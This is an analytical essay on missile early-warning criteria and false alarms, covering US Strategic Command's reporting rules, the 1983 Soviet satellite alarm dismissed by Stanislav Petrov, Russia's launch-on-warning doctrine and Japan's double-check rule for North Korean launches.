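If anomalous reports can never be eliminated, "unambiguous" cannot mean free of false alarms. Hayes notes how often the drafters insist on the word and argues that designing a warning system around unambiguous information is "likely often misleading if not delusional". On a more generous reading, sensor data may be ambiguous, but NORAD has to resolve the ambiguity before a report reaches the president. On either reading, the word sets no limit on how many real attacks a crew may miss or how long it may hold back a report while it checks.

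The instruction comes closest to a definition with dual phenomenology. Strategic Command measured its "warning coverage" by the system's ability to detect launches with both infrared satellites and radar. An infrared or radar system counted as green if it covered at least 75% of the area from which a threat might come, yellow if it covered at least 25% but less than 75%, and red below 25%. Two green systems could therefore leave half the area covered by only one of them, if each covered exactly 75% and their gaps did not overlap.

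The passages on coverage that Hayes quotes concern whether two kinds of sensor could see a launch, and they do not require a crew to withhold a report until both have seen it. Since dual phenomenology determines an event's threat level, a crew could presumably still send a single-sensor report at a lower level. That fits the alarms of 1979 and 1980, when officers held conferences about single-sensor reports and used the other sensors to dismiss them.

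Theater warning had a weaker cross-check, called stereo coverage in the instruction. Two infrared satellites view the same area from different angles, so crews can locate a launch more accurately. The second view also helps crews rule out reflected sunlight, which seldom looks the same from both angles, but not a burning depot, which does. Stereo coverage therefore improves reliability less than adding a radar does.

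A confirmation rule can also enter software without any commander asking for it. In War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, Frank Nuño, a naval officer, and Vaughn Standley, who managed research on nuclear-detonation sensors for the Department of Energy, describe what insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome". The ground software for these sensors can require several of them to agree before it issues a report. A contractor who writes in that requirement has chosen an operating point, one that makes a missed explosion more likely. The remedy is then to buy more sensors, and Nuño and Standley point out that the suppliers sometimes do the systems engineering too, a conflict of interest that procurement rules forbid. They give no figures, and Standley had an interest in the programme's budget, but the mechanism is plausible.

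### False reports and mission failure

Crews in the theater system decide which reports to release using criteria that the instruction sets out in a table, which the censors removed. The instruction also defines the mistakes a crew can make. A false report is a released report of an event that does not meet the criteria or did not occur. If an operator does not release a missile event that meets the criteria, the missed event "constitutes mission failure."

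The 2004 directive used the same two labels, with one small difference in wording. It called a report false if the event did not meet the criteria *and* did not occur. It also called any reported event that met the criteria "valid".

| What the crew does | 2004 directive | 2011 instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a fire that met the criteria | Valid event | False report |
| Reports a fire that did not meet them | False report | False report |
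| Reports a real missile that did not meet them | Not a false report | False report |
| Holds back a real missile that met them | Mission failure | Mission failure |
| Holds back a real missile that did not meet them | Not a mission failure | Not a mission failure |

Under the 2004 wording, a crew that released everything meeting the criteria and nothing else could not commit either error. Under the 2011 wording it could, because releasing a fire that met the criteria would count as an error. The change may be only careless redrafting. If it was deliberate, it gave crews a reason to use their own judgment about doubtful signals, which the older wording had discouraged.

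The labels still favour reporting. A crew that issues a false report sends a cancellation and announces it on a conference call, while a crew that holds back a report of a real missile has failed its mission. If an officer regards a mission failure as 20 times as bad as a false report, then under the cost rule she should release a report when the probability of a real missile is about 5%. For theater warning, this is probably what the commanders wanted. The strength of the incentive in practice depends on how Strategic Command graded its crews. The instruction lists ten measures of effectiveness for this purpose, but all of them are censored. If one of them counts false reports, crews have a reason to be careful that the labels alone do not give them.

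Neither label covers the table's last row, a real missile too faint or too brief to meet the criteria. For the people it threatens, this is the same as any other missed attack. But the operators have made no error, so the fault lies with whoever set the criteria, and the instruction has no term for that kind of mistake.

The incentive is more worrying when the same crew supplies both theater and strategic warning, as at Buckley. People tend to adjust their thresholds too little when circumstances change, so an officer who spends a war releasing theater reports as fast as possible might carry some of that haste over to strategic reports. Hayes contrasts the six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift with the hundreds that combatants may fire in a day of war. Crews also have to decide which kind of missile they are watching. The drafters called a correct classification critical because it "prompts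 certain actions at the operational and strategic levels".

Theater reports reach senior officials quickly. Under the 2004 directive, the crew that first detected a missile reported it on a conference call. The Missile Warning Center in Cheyenne Mountain then asked the other stations what they had seen and summarised the most accurate information. During that call, the mountain's command centre asked the Pentagon to open a second conference to inform senior authorities. Those authorities could therefore learn of an event from a report that crews had released under the looser standard, though the summary followed on the same call as the report. Hayes fears that a mistake in one region could now spread through a centralised system in minutes, whereas in the 1980s loose links between regional commands might have contained it. He cites no case of this happening.

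### Who may change the criteria

The missile warning functional manager's office in Strategic Command had formal control of the system. It had to ensure that warning met the requirements of the president's Unified Command Plan, which divides duties among the commands, and of an instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. It did this through "strict control of the architectures and operational procedures". Operations review boards presumably considered changes to procedures, and configuration control boards considered changes to equipment and software. A separate office certified the satellite data for theater and strategic use. Contractors at Thule had installed the moon filter within weeks, apparently without consulting the bomber force, but an engineer with a similar idea in 2011 would probably have had to take it to a board.

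The functional manager's office was also responsible for promoting new warning equipment, so it both upheld the standards and argued for the programmes that would have to meet them. This dual role is fairly common in military procurement.

Some changes did not need a board. In peacetime, an operator at a theater station had to take two actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander could reduce this to one. Hayes describes the two-action procedure as a way to avoid sharing a detection before anyone has validated it, but the same operator takes both actions, so it guards against accidental release without adding an independent check. Relaxing it saves perhaps a second on each report, which adds up when missiles arrive in salvos, but makes accidental reports more likely when people are readiest to believe them. That risk falls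 mostly on those who receive the reports, not on the site commander.

Strategic Command had also written different release rules for a catastrophe. If both main ground stations failed, the backup would follow these rules and pre-defined reporting times. The emergency threshold was therefore decided in peacetime, so that the surviving crew would not have to choose one.

The theater commanders' preference for speed is turned into a number at some point between the doctrine and the crew, and the 2004 directive gives the best clues to where. The stations kept a database of the geographic areas they watched and of missile profiles, which presumably describe how each type of missile looks to the sensors. Strategic Command's Space Enhancement Division prepared changes to the database through a body called the Profile Working Group. The drafters of the directive wanted new profiles quickly because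 the threat kept changing. Hayes does not mention the group in his account of the 2011 instruction, so the control boards may have replaced it since.

The software also contained what the directive calls "the closeout threshold of the minimum threat missile". To calculate how well a satellite covered an area, it compared this threshold with the faintest signal that the satellite could detect there. The 2011 instruction normally took an early model of Scud as the weakest missile that mattered, and made exceptions for particular areas. Choosing that missile does much to set the alarm threshold, although it sounds like a task for intelligence officers. If a commander asks for warning of a smaller rocket, the engineers have to admit fainter signals, and the crews will see more fires that resemble rockets. The commander accepts those false alarms by making the request, even when thinking only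 of the extra protection.

The censors removed the number itself, the table of criteria, nearly all of a paragraph about NORAD's command director, and the description of what happened once a new profile was ready. Hiding the criteria makes sense because an enemy who knew them could try to design a missile that just failed to meet them. Other omissions protect very little. Hayes reports that outside researchers have located one of the censored relay stations, on Guam, and followed its construction in satellite photographs.

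Strategic Command could name the office that approves a profile, and say whether that office must first estimate how many extra false alarms the profile would cause, without helping an attacker. Hayes would like every nuclear state to share its warning procedures with its adversaries, because these states share so few terms. An adversary would learn most from the rules on what counts as an attack, which are the hardest part for any government to release.

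## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and Russia's launch criteria

Russia does not seem to have published anything like Strategic Command's instruction. Outsiders know Soviet warning rules mainly from memoirs, interviews, semi-official histories and satellite movements. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) distinguished working satellites from dead ones by whether they still corrected their orbits. He and two colleagues proposed a cause for the best-known Soviet false alarm, which Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov dismissed on the night of 26 September 1983.

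### Looking past the edge of the Earth

The Soviet Oko warning satellites flew in long oval orbits that rose to about 39,700 km. From that height, a satellite viewed the American missile fields almost edge-on, near the rim of the Earth. Its infrared sensor could detect a burning rocket motor against space but not against the ground.

According to Podvig, a satellite could see a missile against space only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the missile's position. Each satellite met that condition for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage needed at least four. By simple geometry, a missile must climb about 140 km before a satellite at 12 degrees can see it against space. The designers therefore accepted slightly later detection in return for a cleaner background.

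The clean background was meant to prevent false alarms. American satellites looked down on the whole visible face of the Earth, but according to PBS, watching the edge reduced the chance of mistaking a natural event for a missile. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low cloud at a grazing angle passes through much more air, which absorbs most of it.

Podvig gives other reasons for the design. Soviet industry lacked the sensors and data processing to pick out a missile against the background of the Earth, and the military did not require worldwide coverage. A satellite parked over the equator where it could look down on the United States would have been out of sight of any control station on Soviet soil. Early Soviet satellites lasted only about two years, too short to justify the cost of that orbit. Limiting reflections was probably an added benefit of a design the engineers would have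 had to choose anyway.

The engineers still worried about the sun. They planned for nine satellites, partly so that several could watch the same missile fields at once and direct sunlight or bright clouds would be unlikely to blind them all. This overlap protects against a missed attack, but it protects against a false alarm only if the computer requires confirmation from a second satellite. The events of 1983 suggest that it did not.

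### The night of the alarm

Oko entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). The satellites carried explosives that went off if a satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 destroyed themselves before engineers removed the charges in 1983. *False alarm, nuclear danger* reports nine satellites in orbit that September, while Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, counts seven. The launch record in his earlier article supports the count of seven, since an eighth satellite had blown itself up in August and the system did not reach nine until 1987.

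Petrov was in charge of the satellite control centre at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow, when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States. "The siren howled," he recalled, as quoted in Intel Today's *On This Day* (2025), and a red screen showed the word "LAUNCH". Within a few minutes the computer had reported five launches and raised its warning to a missile attack. It automatically passed the alarm to the command post of the early-warning army, which ran the radars and satellites.

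*False alarm, nuclear danger*, by Geoffrey Forden, Podvig and Theodore Postol, attributes the alarm to sunlight. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was nearing the top of its orbit over northern Europe. Near the autumn equinox, the sun could line up with the satellite and the missile base at Malmstrom in Montana. High clouds there would have had little air above them to absorb the light, and at that angle they could also have acted as mirrors, reflecting far more light than usual. Each new patch of bright cloud would have looked like another rocket.

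The three call this a guess, and it fits the geometry less well than they suggest. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, it was early afternoon in Montana and the sun was about 40 degrees above the horizon. A satellite no higher than 12 degrees would have received a mirror reflection only from cloud surfaces that sloped by about 14 degrees or more. The official investigation reportedly blamed "difficult lighting conditions", which supports sunlight as the cause but doesn't confirm a mirror reflection. U.S. satellites also have to deal with reflected sunlight. Arms Control Wonk (2008) describes how they watch a narrow band of infrared that water vapour absorbs, and why mirror-like reflections are still harder to remove than ordinary ones.

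One semi-official Russian history dates the alarm to July 1983 instead of September, but Podvig suspects this is an error. The sunlight explanation fits September better because it depends on the sun's position near the equinox.

### The computer's threshold and Petrov's

Software determined whether a flash was a launch. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), which Podvig runs, the designers took particular pride in having computers make this assessment instead of people. Petrov later recalled that the system rated the alarm's reliability as the highest. The rating can hardly have measured more than how closely the signal resembled a rocket plume, and a bright enough reflection would resemble one closely. It could not reflect how unlikely an American attack was that night. The crew checked the equipment and programs and found no malfunction, presumably because the software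 was working as designed.

Petrov used other evidence, including pictures from the satellite's smaller telescopes, which did not show a launch. This check was useful but weaker than dual phenomenology, because the pictures came from the same satellite looking in the same direction. Podvig reports that Petrov also thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, that an American attack would not consist of a few missiles, and that the new system had yet to prove reliable.

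The small number of reported missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose the computer's alarm alone had made an attack as likely as not. Suppose also that nine in ten false alarms, but only one in a thousand real attacks, involve only a handful of reported launches. After five reports and no more, the probability of attack falls from 50% to about one in 900. The evidence is weaker in the first minute, when a large attack might also show only a few missiles, and it depends on Petrov being right about American plans.

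Physics Today adds that ground radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing unusual. But the radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, compared with about 30 from the satellites, so even in a real attack they would have shown nothing for the first quarter of an hour. The lack of a radar signal therefore cannot have helped Petrov much if he decided within minutes. Podvig does not include radar among Petrov's reasons.

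Petrov was unusually well placed to doubt the computer. He was deputy head of the department that dealt with the system's combat algorithms and, according to Russia Matters, spent most of his time adjusting the software. An ordinary duty officer might have known much less about its weaknesses. Because Petrov was one of the system's own engineers, the episode is not simply the victory of human judgment over a machine that it is often said to be.

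Soviet officers were also familiar with false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East, while demonstrating the system to a visiting party official, ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Warning of a simulated attack from China reached every command centre up to the General Staff, which directs the armed forces. The early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on alert, and only one division obeyed.

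Podvig counts this distrust among the things that kept false alarms from becoming dangerous. But nearly all the centres would also have ignored a genuine order that looked equally suspicious.

Accounts also differ on what Petrov did. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger*, he "took no action", while Podvig writes that he telephoned the army command centre and insisted that the alarm was false. The second version is more likely, because the alarm had already gone up the chain of command without him, and doing nothing would not have corrected it.

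### Whether a missed correction meant war

The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff were above Petrov in the chain of command. Podvig thinks that one of them would have recognised the error. If none had, the leadership could at most have issued a preliminary command, which switches on the channels that can carry a launch order. In peacetime the launch systems physically cannot carry out an order until they receive that command. The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before anyone gave the order to fire.

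The posture behind this procedure dates from the late 1960s, when a government commission considered launch on warning and recommended absorbing an attack and retaliating afterwards. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. Soviet radars, all on home territory, could not detect an attack early enough to allow a careful decision. In the early 1980s planners began moving towards firing while an attack was still under way, but only after the first explosions.

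Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, thought that Soviet leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig's argument is stronger because it rests on how the command system worked rather than on a guess about how frightened leaders would behave. But Podvig admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. He also writes that the equipment would have allowed a launch on warning data alone, so the restraint came from procedure rather than the equipment.

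On Podvig's account, the cost rule sets quite a low threshold for the preliminary command, because leaders could issue it by mistake without starting a war. His account also makes Petrov's decision less consequential. If Petrov had wrongly dismissed a real attack, the Soviet Union would have lost some minutes of preparation, but it had built its forces to survive that delay.

### What changed afterwards

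The military set up a high-level commission that reported to the minister of defence. It reportedly found that the software had processed the satellite signal wrongly, and the minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer. Petrov believed the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat because blaming an officer was easier than admitting that the army had accepted a flawed system too soon.

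Forden, Podvig and Postol report that engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections, but they do not describe the filter. No available account identifies who approved it or describes how it affected the detection of real launches. A crude filter that ignored detections whenever the sun was behind the missile fields would have left a predictable blind spot of the kind that Thule's moon filter avoided.

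A second viewing angle would remove the need for such a crude filter. In May 1984 the satellite Cosmos 1546 took up a fixed position over the Atlantic, from which it could watch the American missile fields continuously. Forden, Podvig and Postol suggest that it was meant to provide a view free of reflections when the other satellites faced glare. The 1983 alarm may have hurried the satellite into place, but it cannot have been the original reason for the plan, because the Soviet Union had registered the position with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981 and intended to use it from 1982. Podvig adds that, with the new satellite in place, the system could lose several of the others and still watch the fields.

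The new satellite could also be dazzled, but seldom at the same time as the others. It would mainly have reduced false alarms if the software required both views to agree, or missed attacks if the software accepted either one. Nobody has published which rule the software used.

### A system built to recognise a massive attack

Podvig argues that Soviet planners needed only to detect an attack large enough to threaten their ability to retaliate. Their stated goal was full coverage, but their practical decisions suggest this narrower requirement. They did not assign Oko to detect submarine missiles because those missiles alone could not destroy the Soviet strategic forces. A Soviet arms specialist told Podvig that leaders might not have responded to a single missile or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

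The siren sounded for one reported launch in 1983, and the computer distinguished a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch. The massive-attack criterion seems to have governed what the designers built and what the leadership would act on, while the alarm had a much lower threshold. Petrov had no rule for handling a small reported attack, so he decided for himself that nobody starts a war with five missiles.

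A simple model shows the benefit of such a rule. Suppose the satellites have a 60% chance of detecting each real launch, and a false episode like the one in 1983 produces five reports on average, with an 80% chance that each report is followed by another. The alarm threshold could be as low as one report or as high as twenty.

| Event | Alarm at the first report | Alarm at the twentieth |
|---|---|---|
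| False episode | 100% | 1.4% |
| One missile | 60% | 0% |
| 10 missiles | 99.99% | 0% |
| 30 missiles | nearly 100% | 29% |
| 50 missiles | nearly 100% | 99.9% |
| 200 missiles | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Waiting for twenty reports removes about 69 of every 70 false alarms and barely reduces the chance of detecting a large attack. Even if broken satellites cut the chance of detecting each missile to one in five, 200 missiles would still produce about 40 reports, so a system with poor sensors can do the job that Podvig describes. False alarms would fall much further if false reports were independent, but reflections arrive in groups because the same sunlight strikes many clouds.

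The rule fails completely against a strike of fewer than twenty missiles. In 1983 the United States was about to deploy Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe, and Oko could not detect launches from there. Soviet engineers upgraded a Moscow missile-defence radar to cover West Germany, but did not finish until after 1983.

The most serious danger was a small strike on the leadership. Soviet planners had prepared for this with Perimeter, a system of command missiles that could carry launch orders directly to the silos, and a reserve command post that could use it. The post could act only if the preliminary command had authorised it, nuclear explosions had occurred, and it had lost contact with the leaders and the General Staff. If a few missiles reached Moscow before the leaders had responded to an alarm by issuing the preliminary command, the post might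 have had no authority to respond.

Soviet political leaders considered this unacceptable. In a September 1979 decree, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers ordered a second generation of satellites that could look down on the oceans and detect missiles launched from submarines. The first did not go up until February 1991. In the meantime the leadership relied partly on spies. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their "main objective" was "not to miss" enemy preparations for a nuclear strike.

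Andropov, who led the country by 1983, had decided that missing an attack was worse than raising a false alarm. A satellite officer who expected any war to begin with hundreds of missiles and an intelligence officer under orders to miss nothing could look at the events of that autumn and reach opposite conclusions about the base rate of attack.

In January 1995 Norway launched a single research rocket towards the North Pole. A Russian radar detected it, and by all indications an alarm followed. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", a terminal for sending the preliminary command, to confer with his commanders. Podvig doubts this because no independent source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals.

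In a 2001 paper for the Cato Institute, Forden argued that reliable satellites had reassured Russian leaders on the day of the Norwegian launch, and that Russia had since lost most of them. The Oko satellites could not have seen that launch, but they reassured the leaders by detecting no launches from missile fields in the United States.

### "Reliable" data in the 2020 and 2024 documents

In 2020 President Vladimir Putin approved a public policy document on nuclear deterrence that lists conditions under which Russia may use nuclear weapons. One is the "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. A revision in November 2024 added reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", including aircraft, cruise missiles and drones, once they cross the Russian border. Both versions allow the president to use nuclear weapons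 under these conditions but do not require him to.

On paper, this changes the required evidence from an explosion to a sensor reading. If information were "reliable" only after a warhead had landed, the clause about launches would have no purpose. Podvig warns that the wording may only be intended to make an attacker less certain, and that the reasons for Soviet caution, such as Russia's geography, have not changed.

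The 2024 clause requires a massive air attack, but the ballistic missile clause sets no minimum, so one missile would satisfy its wording. Neither clause requires the attacking weapons to be nuclear, and sensors could not establish this in flight. Since the revision, Ukraine has sent large numbers of drones into Russia without provoking a nuclear response, so the threshold in practice must be far higher than a simple count would suggest. A minimum count protects against false reports of missiles in peacetime because real mass launches never happen then, but it protects much less in a war where they are routine and the uncertainty is about what the weapons carry.

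Someone must still turn "reliable" into criteria that a crew can apply. Relying on satellite data alone might give Russian leaders up to 30 minutes to respond to an American land-based missile, but sunlight reflected off clouds could cause another false alarm. Requiring radar data as well would cut the response time to 15 minutes at most. Podvig gives the flight time of a submarine missile fired at Moscow as 17 to 22 minutes, and radar would detect the missile for only part of that time.

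Engineers and General Staff officers most likely wrote the criteria. The software's designers decide which signals count as launches, and a military command probably decides how many launches count as a massive attack. The duty officer at the General Staff's command centre contacts the president only after the centre has validated the alarm. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff then confer on a closed network and can send the preliminary command if they agree. No public evidence shows that any Russian president has approved a false-alarm rate or a minimum number of missiles.

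Soviet designers once set a limit of this kind for a different error, unauthorised launch. They required its probability to be comparable to that of a catastrophic asteroid collision. They could work towards such a figure because they controlled the locks, codes and procedures, but they had no control over the clouds and foreign rockets that caused false alarms. Nor could anyone have tested a sensor against so small a probability.

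It is uncertain how good the sensors are now. In 2002 Podvig thought Russia was unlikely ever to restore them enough to support launch on warning. Ryabikhin's essay for the Nautilus Institute describes the later recovery, in which Russia spent heavily on new missiles and on modernising the warning network. In 2025 Podvig wrote that Russia was technically able to launch on warning of a ballistic missile attack and might be able to detect a massive air attack.

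Postol (2022) claims that poor space sensors and growing American firepower have forced Russia into a posture in which its forces will launch automatically under certain conditions. Podvig reports that Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but that the leadership did not support it and the system never operated that way. Podvig expects a government that cannot trust its warning to discount the alarms and wait, as the Soviet command did, whereas Postol expects it to prepare forces that can launch without a timely decision. The Soviet evidence favours Podvig, but it does not show what Russia has arranged since.

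Podvig thinks that lower command centres may have to confirm most alarms before the General Staff receives them, but that an alarm for a massive launch may reach it automatically, before anyone evaluates it. If so, the alarm most likely to meet the president's definition would reach the General Staff with the least human checking, and its reliability in the first minutes would depend on the software.

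## Japan's second confirmation rule for launch warnings

Most missile-warning rules are secret, but the public can see when a rule for warning citizens fails. North Korean rockets flew over Japan in 1998 and 2009, and the Japanese government has had to decide how sure it must be of a launch before announcing one. Its two main warning channels are Em-Net, which carries messages to local governments, public agencies and the news media, and J-Alert, which the Fire and Disaster Management Agency operates to warn residents directly.

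### A radar report mistaken for a satellite report

In 2009 North Korea said it would launch a satellite between 4 and 8 April. At 12:16 p.m. on 4 April, Em-Net terminals across Japan displayed the message "North Korea appears to have launched a projectile." Television stations interrupted their programmes. North Korea had launched nothing, and the government withdrew the message five minutes later.

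RIA Novosti's *Japan issues false alarm over North Korean rocket launch* (2009) attributes the false alarm to an unknown signal that a military radar picked up, which would make it a sensor error. Computerwoche's *Humans prove weak link in Japanese warning network* gives a fuller account, based on Japanese media reports. A radar station near Tokyo detected something over the Sea of Japan, and its staff told Air Defense Command. Someone there mistook the report for data from an American early-warning satellite and passed it on to the government. According to Arms Control Wonk's *DPRK* (2009), the radar was reportedly a J/FPS-5, a new type with a prototype near Chiba, just outside Tokyo.

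The fuller account is more convincing because it explains how one radar blip became a launch warning. An officer will normally wait to see where a blip goes, but a satellite report means that a sensor has detected the heat of a rocket. The people relaying the blip wrongly described it as a satellite report, which made a weak signal look strong. The announced launch period can only have made them readier to believe it. This was the day's second mistake. According to Harris (2009), an analyst of Japanese politics, the ministry had already wrongly announced a launch at about 10 a.m. The defence minister, Yasukazu Hamada, apologised to the public.

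The real rocket launched at about 11:30 the next morning. A log by Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (2009) shows an Em-Net notice at 11:33, four minutes before the rocket passed over northern Japan. Officials could still announce a launch within about three minutes, a day after the false alarm.

### The double check

The government later adopted a rule that officials called the double check. They would announce a launch only after an American satellite report and definite detection by a radar of Japan's Self-Defense Forces. *Japan* (2013), a chapter in a yearly review by the Defense Ministry's National Institute for Defense Studies, traces the rule to the 2009 mistake but does not name who proposed or approved it.

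Osamu Fujimura, the chief cabinet secretary and the government's main spokesman, defended the rule in 2012. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (2012), he said the experience of 2009 had shown that a single source could be wrong, "particularly with regard to SEW information", meaning the satellite early warning that the United States supplies. If the press accounts of 2009 are right, he misread that experience, because no satellite reported a launch that day.

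The double check might not have prevented the original mistake. An officer with a radar report and what he believed was a satellite report would have thought he had two sources, although both came from the same blip. Asking the American forces whether they had sent anything would have been a better safeguard.

Checking the sensors also does not stop people from sending false messages by accident. In April 2013, according to Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (2013), an employee at the air traffic management centre in Fukuoka mistakenly emailed a report of a North Korean launch. Two days later an aviation official in Osaka did the same from a work phone at home.

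A second source is more useful against a real sensor error. After a North Korean launch on 19 October 2021, the Defense Ministry said there had been two missiles, but the United States and South Korea had counted one. Takahashi reports in *Tokyo retracts claim North Korea test-launched two ballistic missiles on 19 October* that the ministry conceded three weeks later that a radar had mistaken a man-made object in space for a second missile.

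### Forty-three minutes in April 2012

North Korea announced another satellite launch for April 2012, this time on a southward path near Okinawa. On 30 March the Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2012) published a plan for the government to tell the public, local authorities and the media immediately if a launch took place. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (2012) reported that it tested J-Alert twice in the ten days before the launch.

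The rocket went up on the morning of 13 April. The times below come mainly from two press conferences Fujimura gave that day and from a Yomiuri newspaper report reprinted by EX-SKF (2012), a blog critical of the government.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 7:40 | The Defense Ministry receives an American satellite report of a launch |
| About 7:41 | The rocket breaks up |
| About 7:50 | American forces report that their radar has lost the object |
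| About 7:55 | South Korean media report a launch |
| 8:03 | Em-Net message: Japan has not confirmed a launch |
| Shortly after 8:20 | The Prime Minister's Office informs the National Police Agency |
| About 8:23 | The defence minister, Naoki Tanaka, announces the launch |
| 8:30 | Em-Net message: confirmation continues, but no effect on Japan is likely |
| 8:37 | Okinawa's government receives confirmation of the launch |
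| About 10:30 | The government concludes that the object was the announced rocket |

The ministry had its first source almost at once. According to the National Institute for Defense Studies, the satellite report showed a launch and a trajectory, and appeared on screens at the air defence headquarters and the ministry's command post. The 8:03 message did not mention the satellite report. By then, television viewers knew more than local officials relying on Em-Net. At 8:30, several minutes after the minister had announced the launch, Em-Net users were still reading that the government was trying to confirm it.

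The institute blames the double check and a gap in planning, since the exercises before the launch had not included a rocket that fell immediately after liftoff. Fujimura added that satellite data alone could not show whether North Korea had fired the announced rocket, fired a short-range missile or tested an engine on the ground. The possibility of a short-range missile was a fair reason for doubt, but an engine test was a poor explanation for a report that included a trajectory.

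In the Prime Minister's Office of Japan transcript of his second press conference, Fujimura said officials sent the first Em-Net message because the media were already reporting a launch. The message did not depend on either sensor. He thought officials had been right not to use J-Alert, which they kept for objects flying towards Japan.

### Why the radar could not confirm it

One of Japan's new radars stood on Shimokoshiki island, off Kyushu, about 1,000 km from the launch site. At that distance the curve of the Earth hides anything below roughly 60 to 80 km. Spaceflight Now cites a report that American sensors detected an unusually large flare 81 seconds after liftoff, when a big rocket is normally well below that height.

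Some wreckage may have risen higher. Japanese officials reportedly said the rocket peaked at about 120 km, and a South Korean general quoted by VOA (2012) said it began to fall at 151 km. If those heights are right, a radar might have briefly detected falling pieces. Wright (2012) notes in *North Korea's April Launch Failure* that reports conflicted even about when the rocket failed.

Fujimura's account is inconsistent. At the first press conference he said that American forces had reported that the rocket disappeared from their radar. At the second he said that radar "in Japan too" had confirmed that something had been launched, and that it had vanished after about a minute. If a Japanese radar did detect the launch, the double check was complete by 7:42 and cannot explain the delay. He may have meant American data that Japan had received. It is more likely that Japan was still waiting for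 its own radar, as the institute says, because the ministry later wanted to put ships closer to the launch site.

The radar's hit rate depended on how long the rocket flew. It would have been close to 100% for a rocket that reached Okinawa, and close to zero for one that broke up within 90 seconds. Making the radar more sensitive would not have helped.

Yet after a few minutes, the lack of a radar detection was useful evidence. When North Korea launched a similar rocket on a similar course that December, it reached Okinawa in about 12 minutes. By 7:52 on 13 April, a rocket on that course would have been far above the radars' horizon. If the radars detected nothing, either there had been no launch or the rocket had already fallen, and Okinawa was safe in both cases. East Idaho News' *Japan Facing Criticism over Response to North Korean Missile Launch* (2012) quotes Fujimura as saying that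 officials had determined one minute after takeoff that there would be "no impact to Japan". This was what mattered to residents, but officials did not tell them while trying to establish what kind of object it had been.

The satellite report also deserved more trust that week than usual, because a launch had been announced. Suppose officials were certain that a launch would occur during the 25 announced hours, so that the chance in any ten minutes was one in 150. Suppose also that the satellites falsely reported a launch from that site in one ten-minute period out of 10,000, or about once in ten weeks. A report during the announced hours would then be correct about 98.5% of the time. A rule that always requires a second source does not account for the higher chance of a launch during those hours.

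The double check also seems to have had no deadline. Officials could have decided beforehand to publish a satellite report as unconfirmed if radar had neither confirmed nor contradicted it within five minutes. The Canon Institute for Global Studies' *"Satellite" Launch Failure and Japan* (2012) similarly argued for releasing unconfirmed information with a caveat, because delay does more harm. It also argued that senior leaders should make this decision, because people lower down care more about accuracy.

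A caveat may not protect the government much. The false message of 2009 was qualified with the word "appears", but television stations interrupted their programmes anyway. A message saying that an American satellite had reported a launch but Japanese radar had not detected one would have let readers judge the evidence themselves.

### What the reviews changed

Three days after the launch the government set up a verification team under Deputy Chief Cabinet Secretary Saito. It met four times and reported on 26 April. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, Fujimura said that his office and the Defense Ministry had coordinated the response beforehand, and that it had rested on the belief that the missile would not affect Japan's safety. He accepted that the timing and content of the messages needed to improve. He said the government should have given people a "sense of security" as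 well as keeping them safe.

The Defense Ministry's own review concentrated on the sensors. It recommended sending four destroyers with Aegis missile-tracking radar instead of three. The fourth would be there to track missiles, so it would not need interceptors. The ministry also considered moving ships closer to the launch site and sharing more information with the United States and South Korea. These steps would leave a confirmation rule in place but give the second sensor a better chance of detecting a short flight.

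The faster remedy was to stop holding back the satellite report inside the government. The rocket launched at about 9:49 on 12 December 2012. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, the ministry received the satellite report at 9:52 and immediately passed it to the prime minister's Crisis Management Center. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency sent a J-Alert to Okinawa at 9:55, about six minutes before the rocket passed over. The agency had also retrained local staff and, on 3 December, sent the prefectures the Cabinet Secretariat's guidance on when to use each system, according to its magazine (2013).

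Fujimura said that the April improvements had worked. But the December launch was an easy test, because the rocket flew its full course and the old double check might also have confirmed it within a few minutes. Neither Fujimura nor the institute established whether officials waited for radar before sending the J-Alert.

The lessons the Air Self-Defense Force drew from the two launches remain largely secret. In a ruling published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2016), the board that reviews disclosure requests ordered the release of only a few lines the military had censored. It let the military withhold the rest, including passages on communications, training and cooperation with American forces.

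### Warning first and cancelling later

Ten years later the government was making the opposite mistake. On 4 October 2022, when a North Korean missile flew over northern Japan, J-Alert also warned islands south of Tokyo, far from the missile's path. NK News' *Why Japan's ability to detect North Korean missiles may be better* describes how residents of several prefectures received a J-Alert at 7:50 a.m. on 3 November telling them to take shelter. About ten minutes later a second message announced that the missile had passed over Japan. Within an hour the defence minister, Yasukazu Hamada, who had apologised in 2009 during an earlier term, withdrew that claim because the missile had disappeared before it reached the country.

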